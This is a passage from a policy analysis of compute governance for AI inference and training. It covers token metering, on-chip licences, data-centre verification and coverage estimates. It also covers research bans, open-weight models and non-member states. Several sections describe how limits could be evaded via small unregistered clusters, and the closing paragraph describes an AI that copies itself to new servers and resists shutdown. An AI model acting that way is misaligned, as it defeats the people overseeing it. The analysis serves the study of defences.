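Companies that sell access to models already count tokens, because they charge by the token. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report token use for each request, according to Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy of controls on running models. A regulator could convert tokens to FLOP by multiplying them by twice the number of active parameters. Many companies keep that number secret and would have to disclose it.

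Providers also limit how fast each customer can use a model. In May 2026, Anthropic's limits ranged from 30,000 input tokens a minute for new customers to 10 million. Processing 10 million tokens a minute with the 32-billion-parameter model would take about 1.1×10^16 FLOP/s, or 11 H100s at full speed.

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes enforcing limits through the chips themselves. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key so that a "governor" can verify the chip's identity. The governor would normally be the company that sold the chip, though several parties could share control.

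A metered licence would let a chip do a fixed amount of training or inference, measured in time, FLOP or tokens, before it needed a new licence. A licence for 10^20 FLOP would last an H100 about 28 hours at full speed and cover roughly 1,600 of the million-token tasks. Smaller licences would run out faster, so the governor could stop a model sooner by refusing to renew them.

Each chip could also have a list of the other chips it may connect to, and its hardware would block the rest. This would cap the size of a cluster and therefore its speed. Aguirre suggests such lists as one way to enforce a speed limit on a model, along with unspecified, more sophisticated controls. The lists would not limit how many separate clusters ran copies of the same model.

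### How ready the hardware is

Aguirre writes that current AI chips already have the features needed for a first version. Ansari is more cautious. The H100 has counters for arithmetic, memory use and traffic between chips, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. They could work with a cooperative owner but are a weak defence against a hostile one. Ansari therefore says secure metering on the chip still needs research and development.

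One design would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each would count down an allowance and disable some essential circuitry when the allowance ran out. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Another design would add a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip.

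Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they started now, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Experts disagree widely about whether rival governments could rely on these features. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports views ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

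A cap designed for training might also do little to limit inference. In a scheme that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its computing performance. If the cut applied only to arithmetic, an H100 would still have enough computing power to generate about 150 tokens per second with the 32-billion-parameter model. To limit inference, the scheme would have to slow memory access as well.

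### Checking an operator's records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for data centres with thousands of chips. In one layer, operators declare the work their chips have done, and inspectors rerun a sample of it on a small cluster that both sides trust. Sensors measure power use or similar signals to estimate how much work the chips did in total. If the declared work falls short of that total, the chips have also done undeclared work. The same approach works for large-scale inference, provided the operator keeps the necessary data and the inspectors can reproduce the outputs closely enough.

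Inspectors could instead record the data passing between chips, or use security features inside the chips to log the chips' activity. The other methods are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence gathering. These three are available soonest, but they work only if people are willing to talk or unable to hide what they know.

Small deployments are much harder to check this way. If sensors in a data centre with 100,000 H100s have a 1% error, they could miss the work of 1,000 chips, enough to run about 30,000 small agents at the earlier estimate. Staff are also less likely to reveal a small deployment, because few people need to know about it.

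Baker and colleagues think that security features in chips and monitoring the traffic between them might still work at this scale. For example, a developer could encrypt a model's parameters so that only monitored chips can read them. But this protects a model only while its parameters are secret, so it would not help with open-weight models.

### What Ansari rates as feasible

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms in each of two taxonomies, using a four-step scale. For the hardware taxonomy, Ansari reviewed research and policy proposals and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The taxonomy for running models also draws on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms in that taxonomy, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on the other two. The table gives examples from both taxonomies.

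| Rating | Hardware controls (April 2026) | Controls on running models (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls | Token counts, customer accounts, output filters, rate limits, tool permissions, shut-off procedures and nine others |
| Near-term | Chip registries, software location checks, customer identity checks, external limits on links | Logs of which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, proof that a model ran in a secure part of a chip |
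| Needs research | On-chip metering, hardware off-switches, guarantee processors | Cryptographic proof of which model produced an output, hardware certificates for each output |
| Speculative | Limits on links built into chips, joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Energy monitoring for each request |

Some hardware controls have more than one readiness rating. For example, Ansari rates software that identifies training as usable now if the cloud provider cooperates, but as near-term if someone is trying to fool it. In April, Ansari knew of no published study that measured false alarms from power monitoring. Kimpson's experiment now provides a measurement, though only for one chip.

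The September list looks more advanced because it rates 15 of its 20 mechanisms as usable now, which means only that a major provider already sells the underlying technology. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources, three against a user with the resources of a state, and none when the provider itself was a state-level opponent. The list is therefore much better suited to a government regulating companies that broadly cooperate than to rival governments checking each other.

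### Judging whether inference is harmful

An AI agent looking for security flaws runs much the same computation whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them. To tell which, a reviewer needs to see the prompts, the results and the actions the agent takes, and may need to know who the user is.

Commercial providers can see much of how their models are used. They filter prompts and outputs, link requests to accounts, and can slow down, suspend or close an account. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, though some approved customers can opt out of having their content stored. Providers can also restrict which tools an agent may use and run its code in isolation from other systems.

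Under one proposal for more extensive customer checks, cloud companies would verify who rents large numbers of chips and track their chip-hours, with warnings as a customer approached a legal threshold. They would not need access to customers' code or data. Ansari notes that such checks are harder for inference, because providers receive huge numbers of small requests, often from automated programs, rather than a few long bookings.

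Even a very accurate filter would create a lot of work. If a service had 100 million daily users and its filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would have to review 10,000 false alarms a day. Automated review would be cheaper but could introduce further mistakes.

Besides the declared reasoning budgets and safety tests discussed earlier, Caparelli Piochi would require that a model's full reasoning be logged in high-risk uses and shown to auditors on request. The EU could add all three measures to its code of practice without waiting for a research breakthrough. The logs would be especially useful for agents, whose reasoning may be spread over hundreds of calls and the outputs of several tools. Providers don't systematically keep all of these records now.

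Auditors might still draw wrong conclusions from the logs, because the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match what determined its answer. They also can't tell much about an agent's total token use from a declared budget for each call. An agent that makes 300 calls of 50,000 tokens each uses 15 million tokens without exceeding a limit of 50,000 per call.

### Why MIRI would check training first

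The power experiments support MIRI's judgement that new training is much easier to check than harmful inference, at least for chips that inspectors can reach. To enforce a training ban, inspectors need to know what type of work the chips are doing and how much, but they don't need to decide whether each answer is harmful.

MIRI's draft gives inspectors several ways to check declared clusters, including cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. Scher and colleagues are less sure how hard it would be to monitor inference. They note that companies already look for users seeking help with biological weapons, but say it is unclear how complete this monitoring is or whether it would stay reliable as models improve. They warn that it could eventually become impossible to verify that chips are doing only permitted work.

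The comparison is less useful for undeclared hardware, because a power sensor can't detect training on a machine that inspectors haven't found. MIRI's advantage therefore depends first on locating the chips.

### Models on their owners' machines

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't need an account with an AI company, so no provider can filter their prompts, count their tokens or suspend their access. The model may have built-in safeguards, but further training can remove them. Ansari writes that a model running offline on a consumer machine has no shared monitoring system, which leaves hardware controls as the fallback.

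An agent on a private machine may still use outside services. A website operator or email provider can block suspicious activity whatever model is behind it, but it sees only what the agent does on that service and can't measure how much inference the agent uses.

### The cost of reaching small owners

Small sites need far more inspectors per chip than large ones. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. At that rate, the 86 large data centres that Epoch AI tracks, which hold 44% of the world's AI compute, would need 172 inspectors. If another 1% were spread over 25,000 clusters of 16 H100s, those clusters would need 50,000 inspectors. The large sites would probably need bigger teams, but even 100 inspectors at each would total only 8,600.

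MIRI would reduce this burden by moving the chips from small covered clusters into larger data centres, where their owners could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider the move very burdensome, since many companies already rent chips and use them remotely. Moving gaming cards would make much less sense, because people also need them for games.

Remote checks can be much cheaper. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But these checks show only where a chip is. Metering needs new hardware, and judging harm requires access to the model's inputs and outputs.

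Monitoring small owners also raises stronger privacy objections. Aguirre argues that governments could limit oversight to readings such as total computation, without access to data or models, and publish the monitoring software so that people could check it. He still expects objections over privacy and surveillance, even though the initial limits would affect only a few large companies. A meter on a home computer would record when and how much someone used the computer, and a system that judged whether the use was harmful might have to read private messages, medical questions or work documents.

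Confidential computing could allow some of this checking without exposing the data. Both sides agree on a program that examines private information inside a protected part of a chip and reveals only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says recent chips can already support some checks of this kind, though probably not securely against every government. Someone would still have to decide what the program looks for, and a mistake could lead to an investigation of an innocent user.

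Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing because checking it would need more precise methods and could intrude on consumer hardware. They consider this partly a benefit because it limits government overreach, but concede that advanced AI may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous. Ansari cites a warning that lowering compute limits far enough to catch very small AI systems would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses.

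Metering seems much easier to justify in data centres than in homes. In a data centre, it can help confirm an operator's account of how thousands of chips were used. On a single gaming card, it can't show whether an agent is dangerous, so the owner would lose some privacy while the regulator learned very little about the risk.

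## Does the required coverage grow as inference matters more?

Whether the required coverage grows depends on why inference matters more. If a dangerous task takes more inference than before, the same hardware can do less of it, so a regime can leave more hardware uncovered. If the same ability takes less compute to run, the regime has to cover more. The compute needed is falling quickly, so the required coverage is growing for any harm that takes only a fixed level of ability. If a single agent could do the damage, no realistic level of coverage would be enough.

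### A simple coverage model

The calculation below is a simplified illustration and doesn't come from a published source. Suppose a harm takes M agents running at the same time, and each agent uses f H100-equivalents of hardware. If the world has S H100-equivalents in total, the uncovered hardware has to stay below M × f:

- required coverage = more than 1 − (M × f) ÷ S

The best current estimate of S is about 40 million H100-equivalents, counting only data-centre chips. In the earlier examples, f was about 0.03 for a small agent sharing an H100 with 29 others, and about 0.2 for a GLM-5.2 agent on a shared server. For a Kimi K3 agent with eight B300s to itself, f would be at least 18.

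| Agents needed (M) | H100-equivalents each (f) | Uncovered hardware must stay below | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 | 98.75% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 99.875% |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 3,000 | 99.993% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 99.999% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.999999% |

Better chip counts wouldn't change these results much. For 100,000 agents at f = 0.5, the requirement would be 99.81% if S were 27 million and 99.92% if S were 60 million.

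A regime could reach some levels of coverage much more easily than others. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%. An agreement between those two countries would therefore cover at most about 88% of this compute.

| What the regime covers | Coverage | H100-equivalents left over | Agents they could run at f = 0.5 |
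|---|---|---|---|
| The 86 large data centres that Epoch AI tracks | 44% | 22 million | 44 million |
| Every data-centre chip in the US and China | 88% | 4.8 million | 9.6 million |
| All but 1% of the world's data-centre chips | 99% | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| All but 0.1% | 99.9% | 40,000 | 80,000 |

Only the last of these would prevent a harm that takes 100,000 agents. Gaming cards with enough memory to run a useful agent may add 0.7 to 2 million H100-equivalents, and exempting them would leave 14 to 40 times as much hardware uncovered as the model allows for that harm.

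However, the model assumes that whoever wants to cause the harm can use all the uncovered hardware. That makes sense if agents can break into other people's computers and copy themselves there. A group that has to buy or rent its hardware could get only a small share of what is uncovered. If that share is a, the required coverage becomes 1 − (M × f) ÷ (a × S). With a at 1%, preventing a group from running 100,000 agents at f = 0.5 would require coverage of only 87.5%, about what a thorough agreement between the US and China could provide.

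This adjustment doesn't help when M is 1, because one person can own a gaming card, and a regime that covered 99.9% of data-centre chips would leave 40,000 H100-equivalents outside it. Hardware coverage can prevent harms that take a large workforce of agents, such as a secret AI research programme, but it can't stop someone from using one agent to help plan an attack.

### When a task takes more inference

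In the February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord argues that heavier use of inference would make several AI risks easier to manage. A company that has just trained a frontier model can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the number in the millions. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference to perform well, the company can run only 1% as many, and the model has less effect on the world when it is first released.

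The first systems to match humans at a job would also cost more to run. Ord thinks they might at first cost more than a human worker, which would give researchers time to study them and show them to political leaders before the systems spread.

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. In Ord's scenario, training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while inference grows 100-fold. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the training cost, which is falling about fourfold a year, and not the main cost, inference. For the same reason, open-weight models would become less useful to ordinary users and less dangerous in the hands of malicious users.

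In the coverage model, this raises f, the number of H100-equivalents each agent needs. If f rose from 0.5 to 50, a harm that takes 100,000 agents would need 5 million H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the world's stock. Coverage of 87.5% would then be enough, even if one group could use every uncovered chip.

Ord has since softened the claim slightly. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* says in its abstract that heavier use of inference would "somewhat" lower the importance of open-weight models and of securing closed ones.

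The more cautious wording is reasonable because Ord's point about the thief holds for someone who wants to use the model on the scale of a large company, but not for someone who needs help with only a few tasks.

An operator can also take longer instead of using more hardware. The value of f depends on how much computation a task takes and how soon it must be finished:

- f = H100-hours of computation per task ÷ hours available

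The million-token task from the earlier examples takes about 35 minutes on a gaming card. If it took 100 times as many tokens, the same card would need about two and a half days. The delay would matter to an attacker racing to exploit a flaw before the victim fixes it, but not to one who can wait a few days.

Ord's argument also doesn't apply to extra inference used during training, because a distilled model needs none of it when someone runs it.

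### When the same ability gets cheaper

Falling costs push f in the other direction. Ruiloba Portilla estimated how quickly the cost of running the full set of tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell at a given score. The median rate was 73-fold a year. An average weighted toward the better-measured trends was 32,000-fold a year, because OpenAI's o1 was so expensive when it appeared. Without the score level that o1 distorts, that average was 27-fold.

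Those figures are prices, so for someone with a fixed set of chips, the better guide is the roughly threefold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms alone. Even at that rate, a little over four years of progress would cancel out a 100-fold increase in the inference a task needs. At a tenfold yearly fall, two years would be enough.

The table starts with 100,000 agents at f = 0.5, and f falls threefold a year. It also shows what this means for MIRI's draft agreement, which would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents undeclared.

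| Years from now | Uncovered hardware must stay below | Agents one exempt cluster can run | Exempt clusters needed for 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 32 | 3,125 |
| 1 | 17,000 | 96 | about 1,040 |
| 2 | 5,600 | 288 | about 350 |
| 3 | 1,900 | 864 | about 120 |

Today, thousands of owners would have to cooperate to run that many agents on exempt hardware, and someone would probably notice. In three years, a group of about 120 owners could do it.

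The best agents are using more inference, while agents of any given ability keep getting cheaper.

Which trend matters more therefore depends on whether the harm requires a fixed level of ability. Guiding a novice through a known laboratory procedure, running scams, or attacking old software that nobody updates will be about as difficult in three years as it is now, so f will fall and the required coverage will rise. Other harms, such as breaking into a network whose owner uses a leading model to defend it, require a model close to the best available. For those, f follows the frontier and may well rise. Ord's argument is strongest for these harms and weakest for the ones that small groups could cause with open-weight models.

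### The shrinking limit on training clusters

Training has a similar problem. MIRI set its limit at 16 H100-equivalents partly because a cluster of that size would need two years for an illegal training run. If better methods cut the compute needed for an equally capable model to a third each year, a run started one year later would take only eight months. To keep the delay at two years, governments would have to lower the limit to about 5 H100-equivalents after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three. An RTX 5090 gaming card counts as 0.42, so two of them would then exceed the limit.

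The threefold rate comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. The upper end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which examined models from 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and found a 16- to 60-fold reduction a year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
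|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 16-fold | 1 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 60-fold | 0.27 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |

At the highest rate, the limit would fall below a single gaming card within the first year. But the high estimates may measure something other than progress in training methods. A reader commenting on the post accepts a 16- to 26-fold yearly drop in the cost of reaching a benchmark score as reasonable, perhaps slightly high, but argues that training methods improve more slowly than that.

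Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. It notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

Even at the lowest of these rates, no limit on cluster size could stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues concede that a verification regime would last only a few years unless it became "draconian", because ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

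### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the improvement itself. Their draft would restrict research into better training methods for general AI, training spread across many sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

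The compute needed for a given result can fall suddenly as well as steadily. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Governments could plan for a steady decline, but a drop like this might come without warning. An approach other than deep learning might need so little hardware that limits on chips would be useless.

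Barnett reaches the same conclusion and thinks some restrictions would be needed to hold AI progress back for more than a few months.

If data explains most of the progress, a ban on new algorithms would miss a lot of it. The draft partly allows for this, because its definition of training methods includes choosing and generating data. But a ban on improving data would be harder to define, since collecting and cleaning text is ordinary work in many fields.

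### Could a research ban work?

The strongest practical objection is that much of the research takes very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Eight is half of MIRI's limit, and Scher calls clusters that small "effectively undetectable".

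The exception is ideas that help only at scale, because a training limit would keep people from testing them properly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the transformer cut the compute needed for large models by a factor of 10 to 50, while some improvements that depend on scale helped small models little or made them worse. The limit would do less to stop improvements that work equally well at any model size.

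Few people can do this research, which makes a ban easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and they quote the head of an Amazon research lab who would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model. They also list 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblower rewards, interviews, embedded auditors and automated code reviews. An American programme that pays financial-crime whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

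Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold improvement would take 10 to 100 years instead of one, and the 16-chip limit could last for decades. Scher calls the guess speculative. Progress would probably slow less than proportionally, since researchers now duplicate a lot of each other's work.

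The estimate also assumes that people do the research. AI systems already do part of it, and Scher expects them to do a large share, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human experts, especially if they can run on consumer hardware, but monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. The research ban would therefore depend on controlling inference, which MIRI had hoped to leave mostly alone.

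A ban would also restrict speech. Under the draft, countries may not fund, publish or teach banned research. Under the closest American precedent, certain nuclear information counts as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone outside government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued The Progressive to stop it from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

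Much of the disagreement is about where future progress will come from. If progress depends on companies spending billions, governments could stop most of it by cutting off investment, without policing every academic and hobbyist. If someone could find a far more efficient approach through theory alone, even a strict ban might miss it. Modern AI has needed enormous spending so far, which favours the first possibility but doesn't rule out a cheaper approach.

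### Is training or running the real constraint?

If governments stop large training runs, nobody can run a dangerous model, however little compute it would need, until someone manages to train one in secret on modest hardware. That could take a long time, so it can seem that only the compute needed for training should matter.

The compute needed to run a model still matters if its parameters are likely to leak and if someone could make a safe model harmful through further training. One leak would then let other people skip the compute-intensive initial training. The distinction between training and inference would also become less clear if future systems kept learning while they ran, because running them would be a form of training.

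Training a model already takes far more compute than running it. A reader commenting on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that about 8 can run it. The gap widens as models grow, because a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

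Timing settles most of this disagreement. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 years on 16 H100s. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in two years. Until then, training is the main constraint for anyone limited to exempt hardware. But if a company publishes such a model, that constraint disappears immediately for everyone with enough memory to run it.

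### Controlling training before dangerous models exist

Barnett argues for acting before that point. On this argument, a regime may lose the option of restraint if it permits models that could directly cause a catastrophe, help develop such a model, or be modified to do either.

The main reason is that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training at scale also produces many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save versions along the way. A developer might keep one of these copies, which would be much easier than stealing one. Even a government that had deleted its model might be unable to convince a rival that it had.

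Barnett therefore thinks that a developer that trains a dangerous model should at least have its inference monitored, even if it never releases the model. This is still manageable because the developer's chips are mostly in large, known data centres. But once the weights are public, Barnett thinks the model could very likely run on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

This position is convincing about the order of events but hard to apply. Barnett admits that points of no return are unclear and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. Barnett advises acting early, starting with inexpensive steps such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do.

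A training limit introduced tomorrow would come too late to prevent some harms, because people can already download models that turn published security fixes into working attacks. The argument for a training limit still holds for models far more capable than today's open ones, provided governments find out in time that a company is about to train one. Developers could also get around the limit by spreading training across many small, unregistered sites. In response, MIRI suggests tracking chips and limiting unregistered hardware.

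### States outside an agreement

A training limit also has to work in countries that refuse to join because, by MIRI's reasoning, one superintelligence built anywhere would be a disaster for everyone. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing it, and that North Korea built them after signing.

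MIRI addressed this objection in a November 2025 post. Besides building a superintelligence themselves, states outside the agreement could attract researchers from member states, host secret projects for those states, and keep improving algorithms and chips, which would reduce the size of cluster that governments have to worry about. Their companies could also undercut those that follow the rules. Every such state would need monitoring, and the cost might deter others from joining.

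MIRI proposes making membership attractive by sharing access to computing clusters and helping poorer countries with monitoring costs. States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would refuse to import their AI services. Members would also bar their citizens from helping with banned research anywhere in the world. If a state still moved towards superintelligence, the responses would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the hardware.

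Control of chip production makes this plan more plausible than it sounds. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. MIRI expects the chips in other countries to wear out or become obsolete, so the agreement would eventually cover most of the hardware that matters.

Countries other than the US and China already have about 12% of the world's high-end compute. A state with just 1% of the world's stock, or 400,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days with its chips running at half their peak speed. MIRI therefore calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join.

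A state with only 100 H100s would need 64 years for the same run. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after four years the state could match the result in less than 10 months. MIRI concedes that algorithmic progress could cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage, but expects that a state with few chips would need many years to achieve this. That seems reasonable if the state has to do the research alone, but much less reasonable if other countries keep publishing their research.

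The plan is weakest against open weights. If a state outside the agreement publishes a dangerous model, people in member states can run it on exempt hardware. MIRI notes that a more capable foreign model would make inference more dangerous. But refusing to sell chips to the model's developer wouldn't remove the copies people already have, and a ban on downloading a file is much harder to enforce than a ban on importing AI services.

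### Covering inference as well

If dangerous models do appear, governments could try to control the hardware that runs them. In Barnett's account, inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as developing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Either approach would require supervising even small clusters, and Barnett expects this to be far more costly than preventing the models from being trained, perhaps prohibitively so.

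The coverage model supports this pessimism only for harms that require few agents. A hostile company trying to run millions of agents would need a large share of the world's chips, most of which are in data centres that governments could inspect. Barnett similarly argues that if a model becomes dangerous only with a huge amount of inference, it may be possible to run that much inference only on clusters that are already supervised.

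Governments could also raise coverage by changing who owns the chips. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. Those buyers would keep their access to AI, and fewer new chips would end up outside the regime. This wouldn't recover chips already sold, and their number grows with each year the policy is delayed.

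Restricting chips to approved models, which Scher lists among the possible checks, might be less intrusive than reading people's prompts. AI chips could be built to run only programs with an official digital signature, as games consoles run only approved software. For new data-centre chips, this might change little for most users. On gaming cards, it would stop owners from freely running their own programs, and people could avoid the restriction by keeping their old cards. It would also give whoever controls the signatures a lot of power.

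Covering inference in large data centres is therefore worthwhile, because it could prevent harms that require thousands of agents or more. Extending coverage to every capable machine would cost much more and still not stop someone who needs only one agent.

### Preparing for wide access

If governments can't stop people from running dangerous models, they can try to reduce the damage those models do. Companies could fix software flaws faster, laboratories could check orders for dangerous genetic material, and banks could stop relying on voice to identify customers. These defences work whatever hardware an attacker uses, so they still help when a single agent is enough to cause the harm. They also protect against models that are already public.

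Governments would usually have some months before open models catch up, and Pilz, Heim and Brown would use that time to build defences. Greater use of inference compute might lengthen that period a little by making new abilities expensive at first, as Ord suggests.

Scher and colleagues don't think this would be enough. They expect AI to enable at least one technology, possibly biological weapons, that is cheap to attack with and too difficult to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have an advantage in the meantime. For example, it may be possible to secure all critical computer systems eventually, but probably not before someone has an AI that can attack them.

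Scher and colleagues' argument is strong for biological weapons, where a single failure could kill a great many people and a vaccine may take months. It is weaker for fraud and most cyberattacks, where defenders can learn from the first victims. It isn't an argument against adding preparation to other controls, and they call building defences a noble aim.

Preparation offers the least protection against an AI that spreads by itself. Barnett considers a system that can acquire computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. A RAND report examined extreme responses, including electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and shutting down the global internet. Barnett warns that even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.
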